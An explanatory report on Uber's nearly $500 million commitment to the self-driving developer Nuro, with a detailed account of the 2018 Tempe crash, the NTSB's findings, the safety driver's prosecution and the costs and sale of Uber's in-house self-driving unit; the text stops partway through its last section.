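# Uber's $500 million commitment to Nuro and its move from building self-driving cars to funding them

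## What Uber committed to Nuro, and the events that led to it

On June 3, 2026, Reuters reported in *Uber's commitment to self-driving startup Nuro is close to $500 million* that the ride-hailing company Uber had committed nearly $500 million to Nuro, a Silicon Valley developer of self-driving technology. Reuters attributed the figure to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Uber and Nuro declined to comment.

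Uber's $500 million commitment combines its share of an earlier Nuro funding round, a larger, previously unreported investment that came later, and payments that Uber releases only when Nuro meets agreed targets. It was not a single payment made in June 2026, and Uber had not yet paid all of it when the story appeared. According to one of the two sources, Nuro had met the first few targets on time and had received some of the payments tied to them.

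Uber's interest in Nuro was public well before June. In July 2025, the two companies and the electric-car maker Lucid announced a partnership. Their joint statement, published by Lucid (2025), mentions "multi-hundred-million dollar investments" that Uber planned to make in both partners. Reuters later reported the $500 million total for Nuro and outlined the commitment. The total comes from two anonymous sources, but it is consistent with the investments Uber had already said it would make.

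The partnership aims to put self-driving taxis on Uber's app. Uber once planned to build such cars itself, through an in-house unit called the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). The unit dates from 2015, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In March 2018 one of ATG's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Almost three years later another developer, Aurora, took over the whole unit, and Uber now pays outside firms for the technology it had tried to own.

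### The three companies

Uber started in 2009 as a service matching drivers with riders. By July 2025 it operated in 70 countries and averaged 34 million trips a day. It has no self-driving system of its own and instead offers its app and its riders to companies that have one. Besides Nuro, its partners include Alphabet's Waymo, the Chinese technology company Baidu, the British startup Wayve and the American electric-vehicle maker Rivian.

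Two former Google engineers founded Nuro in 2016, as Carscoops recounts in *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash*. The company first built small delivery vehicles that carried goods but no people. In 2024 it switched to licensing its technology to carmakers and ride services. That technology, the Nuro Driver, is a package of software, sensors and computer that carmakers can build into their own vehicles. Nuro's other backers include the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

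Lucid is a California company that makes luxury electric cars and assembles them in Arizona. It sells a sedan, the Air, and an SUV, the Gravity, which Uber and Nuro are turning into a taxi. In *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, Kothari writes that Lucid has burned through billions of dollars without selling cars in large numbers and increasingly looks to self-driving taxis for volume and revenue.

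Under the July 2025 plan, Lucid builds the vehicles and installs the self-driving hardware on its assembly line, Nuro supplies the software, and Uber or its fleet partners own and operate the cars. Rides will be available only through Uber.

### Robotaxis, Level 4, safety drivers and driverless testing

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers, with or without a human on board as backup. For example, the Waymo cars that pick up Uber customers in Austin, Texas, are robotaxis. The converted Lucid Gravity is still in development. Its makers already call it a robotaxi, but they do not expect to sell rides to the public before 2027.

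Level 4 is a grade on the engineering body SAE International's scale, from 0 to 5, of how much of the driving a car does. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set areas and conditions, and needs no human to take over there. At the lower levels most new cars reach, the car may steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere a human could. Nuro's California test permit gives an idea of the limits a Level 4 car might have. The permit lets the Gravity drive without a human at the wheel in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, by day or night, at up to 45 mph, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site.

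Most self-driving cars spend a long time on the road with a safety driver, often called an "operator" in official documents, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the car and takes over when needed. In April 2026 some Uber employees in San Francisco could order a Gravity through the company's app. The car drove itself with a safety driver behind the wheel throughout, The Next Web reported in *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. The car that killed the pedestrian in Tempe also had a safety driver.

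Driverless testing means testing on public roads with no safety driver in the car, before a service opens to the public. Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced in November 2026 that they had begun it in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, four neighboring cities in Santa Clara County, south of San Francisco.

Part of Uber's money depends on Nuro moving from self-driving cars to driverless ones. News stories often use the two terms interchangeably, but the cars in the April rides were self-driving and had a human on board ready to correct their mistakes. A driverless car has no such person, so the system has to handle its own errors.

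### Timeline

- 2015: Uber sets up ATG, with headquarters in Pittsburgh, to develop a self-driving vehicle.
- March 18, 2018: An ATG test car strikes and kills a woman in Tempe. The next day Uber stops testing on public roads at all of its centers.
- December 20, 2018: ATG returns to public roads in Pittsburgh, with San Francisco and Toronto to follow, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Uber is testing self-driving cars on city streets again* (2018).
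- December 7, 2020: Aurora (2020) announces that it is acquiring ATG. The deal closes in January 2021, according to Uber's quarterly results, which Collision Repair Mag reproduced.
- July 17, 2025: Uber, Lucid and Nuro announce their partnership. Uber aims to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid vehicles over six years, a figure that later rises to 35,000.
- June 3, 2026: Reuters reports that Uber's commitments to Nuro add up to nearly $500 million.
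- November 24, 2026: The three companies announce the start of driverless testing in the San Francisco Bay Area.
- First quarter of 2027: The companies plan to open the service to the public in the Bay Area.

That last date has already moved. In July 2025 the partners expected to launch in a major US city during 2026, and Reuters still gave late 2026 as the expected date when it reported on the Nuro funding. A delay of a few months is small for an industry with years of false starts, but the launch is still only planned.

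### Where the usual account goes wrong

Uber paused its self-driving program right after one of its cars killed someone in 2018, and gave up the program, ATG, only later. Many accounts merge these events and say Uber quit because of the crash. Carscoops wrote that the crash "pushed Uber out of the self-driving business." *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) says the company abandoned its program "nearly 10 years ago" after the crash and a trade-secrets lawsuit, but Uber gave up ATG less than six years before Maxwell wrote.

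Uber described the halt of March 19, 2018 as a precaution while it reviewed its testing procedures and safety culture. A week later, Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test there, so the company could no longer decide on its own to resume. By late May, as Bloomberg reported in *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018), Uber had decided to end its Arizona testing permanently and was trying to get its cars back on roads elsewhere within months. This decision is probably one source of the confusion, since Uber closed its Arizona testing but kept the self-driving program.

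ATG resumed testing in December 2018 on a much smaller scale. When the NTSB adopted its final report in November 2019, the unit was testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash. Its staff, however, had not shrunk. The NTSB counted more than 1,000 employees at the time of the crash, and Smart Cities Dive (2020), citing *Wired*, reported 1,200 at the time of the sale. Such a large staff makes it unlikely that Uber had decided in March 2018 to stop building self-driving cars.

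Uber decided to sell ATG at the end of 2020, under different circumstances. The Associated Press (2020) presented the sale as part of Uber's downsizing after the coronavirus pandemic had severely hurt its revenue. Uber remained involved in self-driving cars by investing $400 million in Aurora as part of the same deal and agreeing to work with it to bring the cars to the Uber app.

The crash may still have influenced that decision. Nine months without road tests and a cautious return must have delayed ATG, and a program that is further from a product is harder to defend when money runs short. But the crash would have been one of several influences, and Uber made the decision more than two and a half years later. The order of events alone does not show that the crash played a part.

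The woman killed in the crash was a 49-year-old pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, though Carscoops called her a cyclist. The distinction has some technical importance because the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

Reuters described Uber's $500 million as commitments, a term that covers both money already paid and money promised. The figure is also often misread as money already invested. Carscoops, for example, stated that Uber had reportedly invested the full amount, although the same article explains that the money came in stages and that some of it depends on future targets. In June 2026, Nuro still had to test without a safety driver, carry passengers in driverless cars and expand the service in 2027, and Uber was withholding money tied to each step. If Nuro falls short, Uber could presumably pay less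 than $500 million.

Uber's $500 million commitment to Nuro is also easy to confuse with the separate $500 million it has put into Lucid. Uber reached the Lucid total in April 2026, when it announced a further $200 million, as Maxwell notes. Together, the two sums bring Uber's backing for this one robotaxi to nearly $1 billion, before it has bought the cars.

### What Uber exchanged

With ATG, Uber employed the engineers who wrote the driving software and the safety drivers who monitored it, and it decided where and how fast the cars would go. Uber would have owned the result if the work had succeeded. Now Nuro develops the system and leads the work of showing that it is safe, while Uber contributes capital, a fleet and a very large number of riders.

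Whether Uber made a good exchange depends on what it gave up with ATG, what its money now buys from Nuro, and how much it still needs from companies it does not control. One of those companies, Waymo, currently supplies robotaxis to Uber's customers in Austin and Atlanta but plans to end that arrangement in January 2028 and offer rides in both cities through its own app.

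## The 2018 Tempe crash and its causes

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, ATG's software was driving a modified Volvo XC90 north on Mill Avenue in Tempe when the SUV hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She died at the scene. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, and the software had been in control for 19 minutes.

Uber had written the software, trained Vasquez and chosen the route, so most of the causes were the result of Uber's decisions. The fullest evidence is in the NTSB's final report and its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*. Both rely on logs that ATG supplied. Investigators checked the speeds against Volvo's recorders in the car and found that they agreed, but the record of how the software interpreted its surroundings comes from ATG alone.

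### The last six seconds

The SUV carried radars, cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. From their data the software placed each object it detected in one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted where the object would go and planned the car's path around it. The logs give this sequence for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Prediction and response |
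|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her for the first time; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and traveling along the left lane |
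| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; steering around her is no longer possible; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the SUV's path; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
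| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed from about 45 mph to 39 mph, mainly because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection. The logs do not show whether the software had begun its planned slowdown for Herzberg before Vasquez took the wheel.

### Why the software did not predict her path

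The software predicted an object's movement from a record of where it had been, called its tracking history, and a goal based on the object's class. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of traveling along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history and started a new one.

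Herzberg was walking steadily from the median on the SUV's left toward the lane it was in. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of that movement. When a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the SUV, as a car or a cyclist would. It did not predict that she would be in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in its lane. Even then, it treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking toward.

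ATG had also made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software could project a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. ATG knew about the hazard. Its safety drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on test drives, and their closed-course training simulated jaywalkers with motorized dummies. The NTSB accepted that a system under development would misclassify objects, but criticized ATG for not having other layers of protection against such errors.

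### The brakes

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, and ATG's rules for emergencies then applied. ATG defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (about 0.71 g) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit.

In an emergency, the software first delayed braking for one second, which ATG called action suppression. During that second it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. ATG said it used the delay because it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. The fear was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended ATG's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents it recorded between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, although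 the NTSB did not attribute those to false alarms.

If braking within ATG's limits could still prevent the crash after the one-second delay, the software braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though braking up to those limits could have softened the impact. Vasquez heard the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but ATG had arranged for it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control. ATG and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

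Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was traveling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to handle pedestrians. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, supports the result. A standard XC90 driven toward a dummy pushing a bicycle either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

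When ATG returned to public roads that December, it had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority, and left Volvo's braking on. It had also stopped discarding tracking histories, allowed for jaywalkers and removed the one-second delay. In nine months, ATG and Volvo had overcome real obstacles to running both braking systems together.

### What earlier braking could have done

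The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At first detection the SUV was moving at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 meters per second, and was about 350 feet from Herzberg. Assume that it brakes in a straight line on the dry road at ATG's own maximum of 7 meters per second squared:

19.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 28 meters, or about 92 feet

The one-second delay would add about 20 meters, and ATG's limit on how quickly braking force could build up would add another 13, bringing the total to about 61 meters, or 200 feet. Even under all of ATG's restrictions, the SUV could have stopped about 150 feet short of Herzberg.

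That figure is the most that early detection could have offered. A self-driving car that braked hard for every object in a neighboring turn lane would be unusable, so at 5.6 seconds the software would have needed to predict that Herzberg would keep walking. NTSB investigators asked ATG whether its revised software could have made that prediction, and ATG reran the crash with a version from September 2018. It reported that the new software correctly identified her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. ATG ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

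Judging from its logged speeds, the SUV was about 73 feet from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash, and it needed 87 feet to stop at the maximum braking ATG allowed. If the software had started braking then, without the one-second delay, the SUV would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of the actual 39, because ATG limited how quickly braking force could build up. ATG later quadrupled that limit, which by the same calculation would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph. The delay therefore mattered less than the 4.4 seconds before it, when the sensors had detected Herzberg but the software kept predicting that she would stay out of the SUV's path.

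### The safety driver and her phone

ATG's design relied on Vasquez to act in an emergency, and she was not watching the road. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

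Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which safety drivers report problems to ATG, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's logs show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Video shows her putting a phone in the console before the drive, and a streaming service's records show that a television program played on her account throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the program was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She was looking away from the road in either case, but the accounts differ on whether she was watching television or reading work messages.

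Herzberg was visible in time for a driver to avoid the crash. Four days later, police recreated the scene at the same hour with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and a second officer driving the SUV could see the first from 637 feet away. The NTSB noted that the road was much better lit than it looks in the dashcam video.

Investigators allowed for the possibility that even a careful driver might not have scanned the turn lanes while rounding the bend before the crash site. The SUV left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. This estimate is cautious because it deducts the full 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time available, as though the car kept its speed while braking. A car braking to a stop covers only about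 half the distance it would at constant speed, so a driver would have had roughly one second more.

### Automation complacency

Vasquez had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and ATG's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, the car prompted her to take over once, for about ten seconds. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop checking it, a decline in attention called automation complacency. Studies have found it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and it gets worse as the machine improves because the supervisor sees fewer failures. The NTSB concluded from this research that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

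Google had already found that people stopped paying attention when supervising its self-driving cars. In 2013 it let employees commute in its test cars and told them to watch the road, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The employees typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep on the highway. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to aim for cars that needed no human supervision.

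ATG relied on the safety driver as its main protection in an emergency. It required drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and banned phones. These rules could work only if drivers followed them for hours while almost nothing happened, and ATG rarely checked. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors usually watched the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video.

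ATG had reason to worry about drivers' phone use before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine of them and fired the other nine. The true number was probably higher because ATG seldom checked. Wired interviewed two of the fired drivers. One had taken a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. Managers then showed him a video of him still typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember doing.

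### From two people to one

When Vasquez began training in mid-2017, each test car carried two people. The safety driver watched the road, and an "event tagger" in the passenger seat recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October 2017 ATG gave both jobs to the safety driver, less than six months before the crash. ATG told the NTSB that the new dashboard tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

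The change removed a colleague who also watched the road and would have noticed the driver using a phone. It also gave the remaining driver a reason to look away from the road, since she now had to use the tablet herself. Both fired drivers who spoke to Wired said they would not have taken their photos with another person in the car.

Former employees told Wired that managers urged them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber was boasting that its cars drove 84,000 miles a week. Some staff believed Uber had removed the second person from each car to spread its labor costs over more driving, but Uber says cost played no part. Jonathan Barentine, who trained safety drivers in Tempe, said his fellow trainers were very uneasy about the change.

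On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed a warning to company executives and lawyers. He complained that some drivers in the car program seemed poorly trained and that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He asked Uber to put a second person back in each car and to shrink the fleet sharply. At least one insider had seen the risk, but five days gave Uber very little time to act on his warning.

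Despite its size, ATG had no full-time safety manager to assess such warnings. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, handled safety as an extra duty. ATG also had no safety division, formal safety plan or safety management system. Airlines and other transport companies commonly use such a system to identify risks across the company, control them and check that the controls work. ATG's policy called for drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one, even on the night Herzberg died. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue affected Vasquez, but it treated the missing tests as evidence that ATG did not enforce its own rules.

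### Arizona's oversight

Arizona did not require ATG to explain how it would keep its tests safe. In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that allowed self-driving tests on public roads without an application. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required developers to confirm in writing that they met a few basic conditions, but only if they tested cars with nobody inside. ATG did not file a confirmation because it always had someone in the car.

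Uber had chosen Arizona over California, which had stricter rules. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Wired recounts that Ducey publicly invited Uber to Arizona within hours and that trucks set out with the cars the next day. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked developers to describe their safety measures, but it made these reports voluntary and did not assess them.

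A permit process might not have revealed that Vasquez was using a phone, but it could have made ATG explain how it kept a lone safety driver attentive, which ATG would have struggled to do. Arizona suspended Uber after the crash but did not change its rules. When the NTSB finished its report 20 months later, any other developer could still test there as ATG had.

### The NTSB's findings and recommendations

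The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to the unit's inadequate safety culture.

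The agency also named as factors the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. Signs in the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet away, but the median also had a decorative brick surface that looked like a footpath leading to the road where she crossed. The city of Tempe replaced the brick with rocks after the crash.

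The NTSB addressed the software's failures in separate findings and did not name them in its probable-cause statement. It concluded that ATG's limits on emergency braking and its decision to switch off Volvo's system had both made public testing riskier.

The NTSB cannot order anyone to act on its advice. The NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations in December 2019:

- NHTSA should require every developer that tests on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and should evaluate these reports, including the plans for keeping safety drivers attentive. These were two separate recommendations.
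- Arizona should require an application that explains how a developer will manage the risks of crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and should have a group of experts review it before granting a permit. These were also two recommendations.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, should tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same process.
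- ATG should finish setting up its safety management system.

### The settlement and the criminal case

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that by avoiding a lawsuit, Uber also avoided a court ruling that might have set a precedent on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone.

The criminal case took more than five years. The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter of March 4 that does not explain the conclusion. Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, because the dashcam video probably gave a false impression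 of the scene.

On September 15, 2020, Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation with no prison time. The offense was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

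Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. She is a transgender woman and had said she feared assault in a men's prison, which gave her reason to avoid a trial whatever its likely outcome. Her plea is therefore limited evidence of how responsibility for the crash should be divided.

### Did too much of the blame fall on Vasquez?

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street-safety advocates objected that prosecutors had charged her but not her employer or the car's designers. At her sentencing, her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

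The human-factors writer Marc Green makes a similar criticism of the NTSB in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that the agency described a predictable loss of vigilance after 72 uneventful trips, yet named the person who lost vigilance as the cause and Uber as only a contributing factor. Green also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it locates the fault in the supervisor's mind. On his website, Visual Expert, he faults the Tempe police for ignoring the evidence that people supervising self-driving cars perform much worse than ordinary drivers.

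Prosecutors argued that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. She knew the rule against phones, and a poster about it hung in the garage she left that night. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, made the same point in a separate statement, but he also called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticized both Uber and NHTSA. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's seat could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but a driver watching the road would have had at least two seconds to notice Herzberg and brake.

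Research on vigilance explains a wandering mind better than it explains a decision to play a television show at work, and on the evidence Vasquez bears real responsibility for Herzberg's death. But Green is right that the NTSB's ranking fits poorly with its own analysis, which calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". ATG caught 18 of its safety drivers using phones in less than a year, and in that period it removed the second person from its cars. It still relied on the remaining driver in the emergencies where its software would not brake hard. Alex Lemann, a law professor, described the software's faults as obvious programming missteps in Marquette Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All*. Vasquez could guard against these faults only by watching the road, but ATG could have corrected most of them before the crash.

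## What Uber's own program cost and how it ended

ATG was about three years old when one of its cars killed Herzberg, and Uber kept it for almost three more. Between 2016 and 2020 Uber spent roughly $2 billion on ATG and some smaller projects, including flying taxis. It then gave Aurora the unit and $400 million in cash in exchange for Aurora shares.

### Why Uber wanted to own the technology

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and its chief executive until June 2017, called self-driving cars "existential" for the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). Uber passes most of each fare to the driver and keeps the rest. In the last quarter of 2020, it kept 21.7 percent of what riders paid, including taxes and tolls. Kalanick feared that a competitor whose cars needed no driver could charge much less for the same trip. Uber could match that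 price only by paying its drivers less, and many of them would then leave.

Removing the driver saves only part of the driver's share, because the owner of a robotaxi fleet has to provide the cars and pay for fuel, repairs and cleaning, all of which Uber's drivers cover themselves. But a robotaxi can work most of the day without wages, so Kalanick had good reason to expect a large saving if the technology worked.

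Uber also hoped that self-driving rides would become cheap enough to compete with owning a car, which would bring in people who drove themselves. In the prospectus for its May 2019 stock market listing, Uber (2019) put the average cost of owning and running a car in the United States at 75 cents a mile. Its customers had traveled about 26 billion miles in 2018, less than 1 percent of the distance people covered on car trips of under 30 miles in the countries where it operated.

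By the time of the listing, Uber had become more cautious about self-driving cars. Dara Khosrowshahi had replaced Kalanick in September 2017, and the company now expected a long period of "hybrid autonomy", in which self-driving cars would take easy trips, such as a well-mapped route in good weather, and human drivers would take the rest. Uber would also need human drivers when a concert or a football game ended, because demand would exceed what a busy self-driving fleet could handle. Uber argued that it was unusually well placed for this period because it could choose between a human driver and a self-driving car for each trip.

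That argument favors Uber, but it weakens the case for owning ATG. If self-driving cars can serve only some trips for many years, the companies that make them will need a partner with riders and human drivers, and Uber can get the cars from them. The threat Kalanick described is most serious if one company's cars can suddenly go everywhere.

Uber had planned for both possibilities. It was working with Volvo on its own self-driving fleet, and from August 2018 it planned to put ATG's system into Toyota vehicles. Under another plan, announced in January 2017, the German carmaker Daimler would own and operate self-driving cars and offer them through Uber's app. Uber was therefore prepared to carry another company's robotaxis almost four years before it gave up on building its own.

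### Carnegie Mellon, Otto and the first passengers

Uber started ATG in Pittsburgh in 2015 with 40 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Carnegie Robotics, a local engineering company. Carnegie Mellon had been a leading center of self-driving research since the 1980s, so Uber gained a team in a few months that would otherwise have taken years to assemble.

In August 2016 Uber announced that it was buying Otto, a self-driving truck startup less than a year old. Press reports put the price at about $680 million in Uber stock. Otto's co-founder Anthony Levandowski had been a senior engineer in Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. Uber put him in charge of its self-driving work.

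A month later Uber began offering some customers in Pittsburgh rides in self-driving cars, with a safety driver at the wheel. By early 2019 ATG had completed tens of thousands of passenger trips. These rides gave Uber publicity and useful data, but they saved no labor because each car carried at least one employee, and at first two.

The San Francisco tests that ended with Uber's move to Arizona extended this service. Uber argued that it did not need a permit because a person was constantly watching each car, but the state ordered the cars off the road after about a week, as Maxwell recounts. In March 2017, a year before the fatal crash, one of Uber's cars flipped over after a collision in Tempe.

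### Waymo's trade-secrets suit

In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before he left Google and that Uber had used Waymo's lidar designs. Uber later told investors that its business had suffered in early 2017, first from a campaign urging people to delete its app and then from allegations of workplace discrimination and harassment.

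Levandowski stopped leading Uber's self-driving research in April 2017, as Fortune reported, and Uber fired him in May. Waymo's case against Uber went to trial in February 2018, and the companies settled within a week. Waymo received 0.34 percent of Uber's equity, worth about $245 million at the $72 billion valuation they used, and Uber agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software.

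The settlement cost Uber more than it had spent on ATG and its other technology programs in all of 2016. Uber paid in shares, so the settlement did not reduce the cash available to ATG. The larger loss was probably time, because ATG had lost the executive Uber bought Otto to hire, and its engineers had worked for a year under the threat of a court order restricting their sensors.

Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Levandowski was convicted in 2020 of stealing a trade secret from Google and sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

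### What Uber spent

Uber first published ATG's costs in its 2019 prospectus. The figures combine ATG with "Other Technology Programs", mainly a flying-taxi project called Elevate, without a breakdown. The 2016 to 2018 figures come from the prospectus, and the quarterly figures for 2019 and 2020 are derived from Uber's later results.

| Year | Spending on ATG and other technology programs | ATG's main activity |
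|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $230 million | Starts passenger rides in Pittsburgh; tests in San Francisco without a permit |
| 2017 | $384 million | Expands testing in Arizona |
| 2018 | $457 million | Stops road tests for nine months after the crash |
| 2019 | $155 million in the fourth quarter | Tests on a short loop in Pittsburgh; raises $1 billion from outside investors |
| 2020 | $97 million in the fourth quarter | Agrees to join Aurora |

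For the last two years, Uber reported a loss for ATG and the other programs of $130 million in the fourth quarter of 2019 and $72 million in the fourth quarter of 2020. Toyota reduced the loss in each quarter by paying $25 million toward joint development, so the table adds that money back. If the two quarters were typical of their years, Uber spent about $1 billion in 2019 and 2020 combined, on top of nearly $1.1 billion in the three years before.

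The resulting estimate of roughly $2 billion includes spending on flying taxis, which makes it too high for ATG alone. It leaves out the price of Otto, the Waymo settlement, Uber's 2015 spending and, for the last two years, the shares Uber gave employees as pay.

For this money, ATG had built more than 250 self-driving vehicles by early 2019 and collected data from millions of miles of testing. It had no commercial product. The only revenue Uber reported for the unit came from engineering work for Toyota, which paid $17 million in the third quarter of 2019 and $25 million a quarter after that.

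Spending rose by 19 percent in 2018, even though ATG's cars stayed off public roads from March to December. Engineers account for most of the cost of such a program, and Uber kept its engineers while the cars were parked, so the pause saved little money.

ATG was expensive but was never the main reason Uber lost money. The company had used up $10.7 billion in nine years, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Has Burned Through $10.7 Billion in 9 Years* (2018). The $614 million that Uber spent on ATG and the other programs in 2016 and 2017 equals about 6 percent of that. As the rest of the business improved, spending on the programs rose from 9 percent of Uber's operating loss in 2017 to 15 percent in 2018.

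Even so, ATG was not the best-funded developer. Carrier Management (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise had outspent it, and Waymo had the backing of Alphabet, which was highly profitable. Both competitors could afford to lose money on self-driving cars for longer than Uber could.

### From the crash to a $1 billion investment

Uber closed parts of its self-driving operation in the months after the crash. In May 2018 it ended testing in Arizona and laid off about 300 people there, most of them safety drivers. In July it laid off about 100 more safety drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and created 55 jobs for "mission specialists", who had more training and also worked on the test track.

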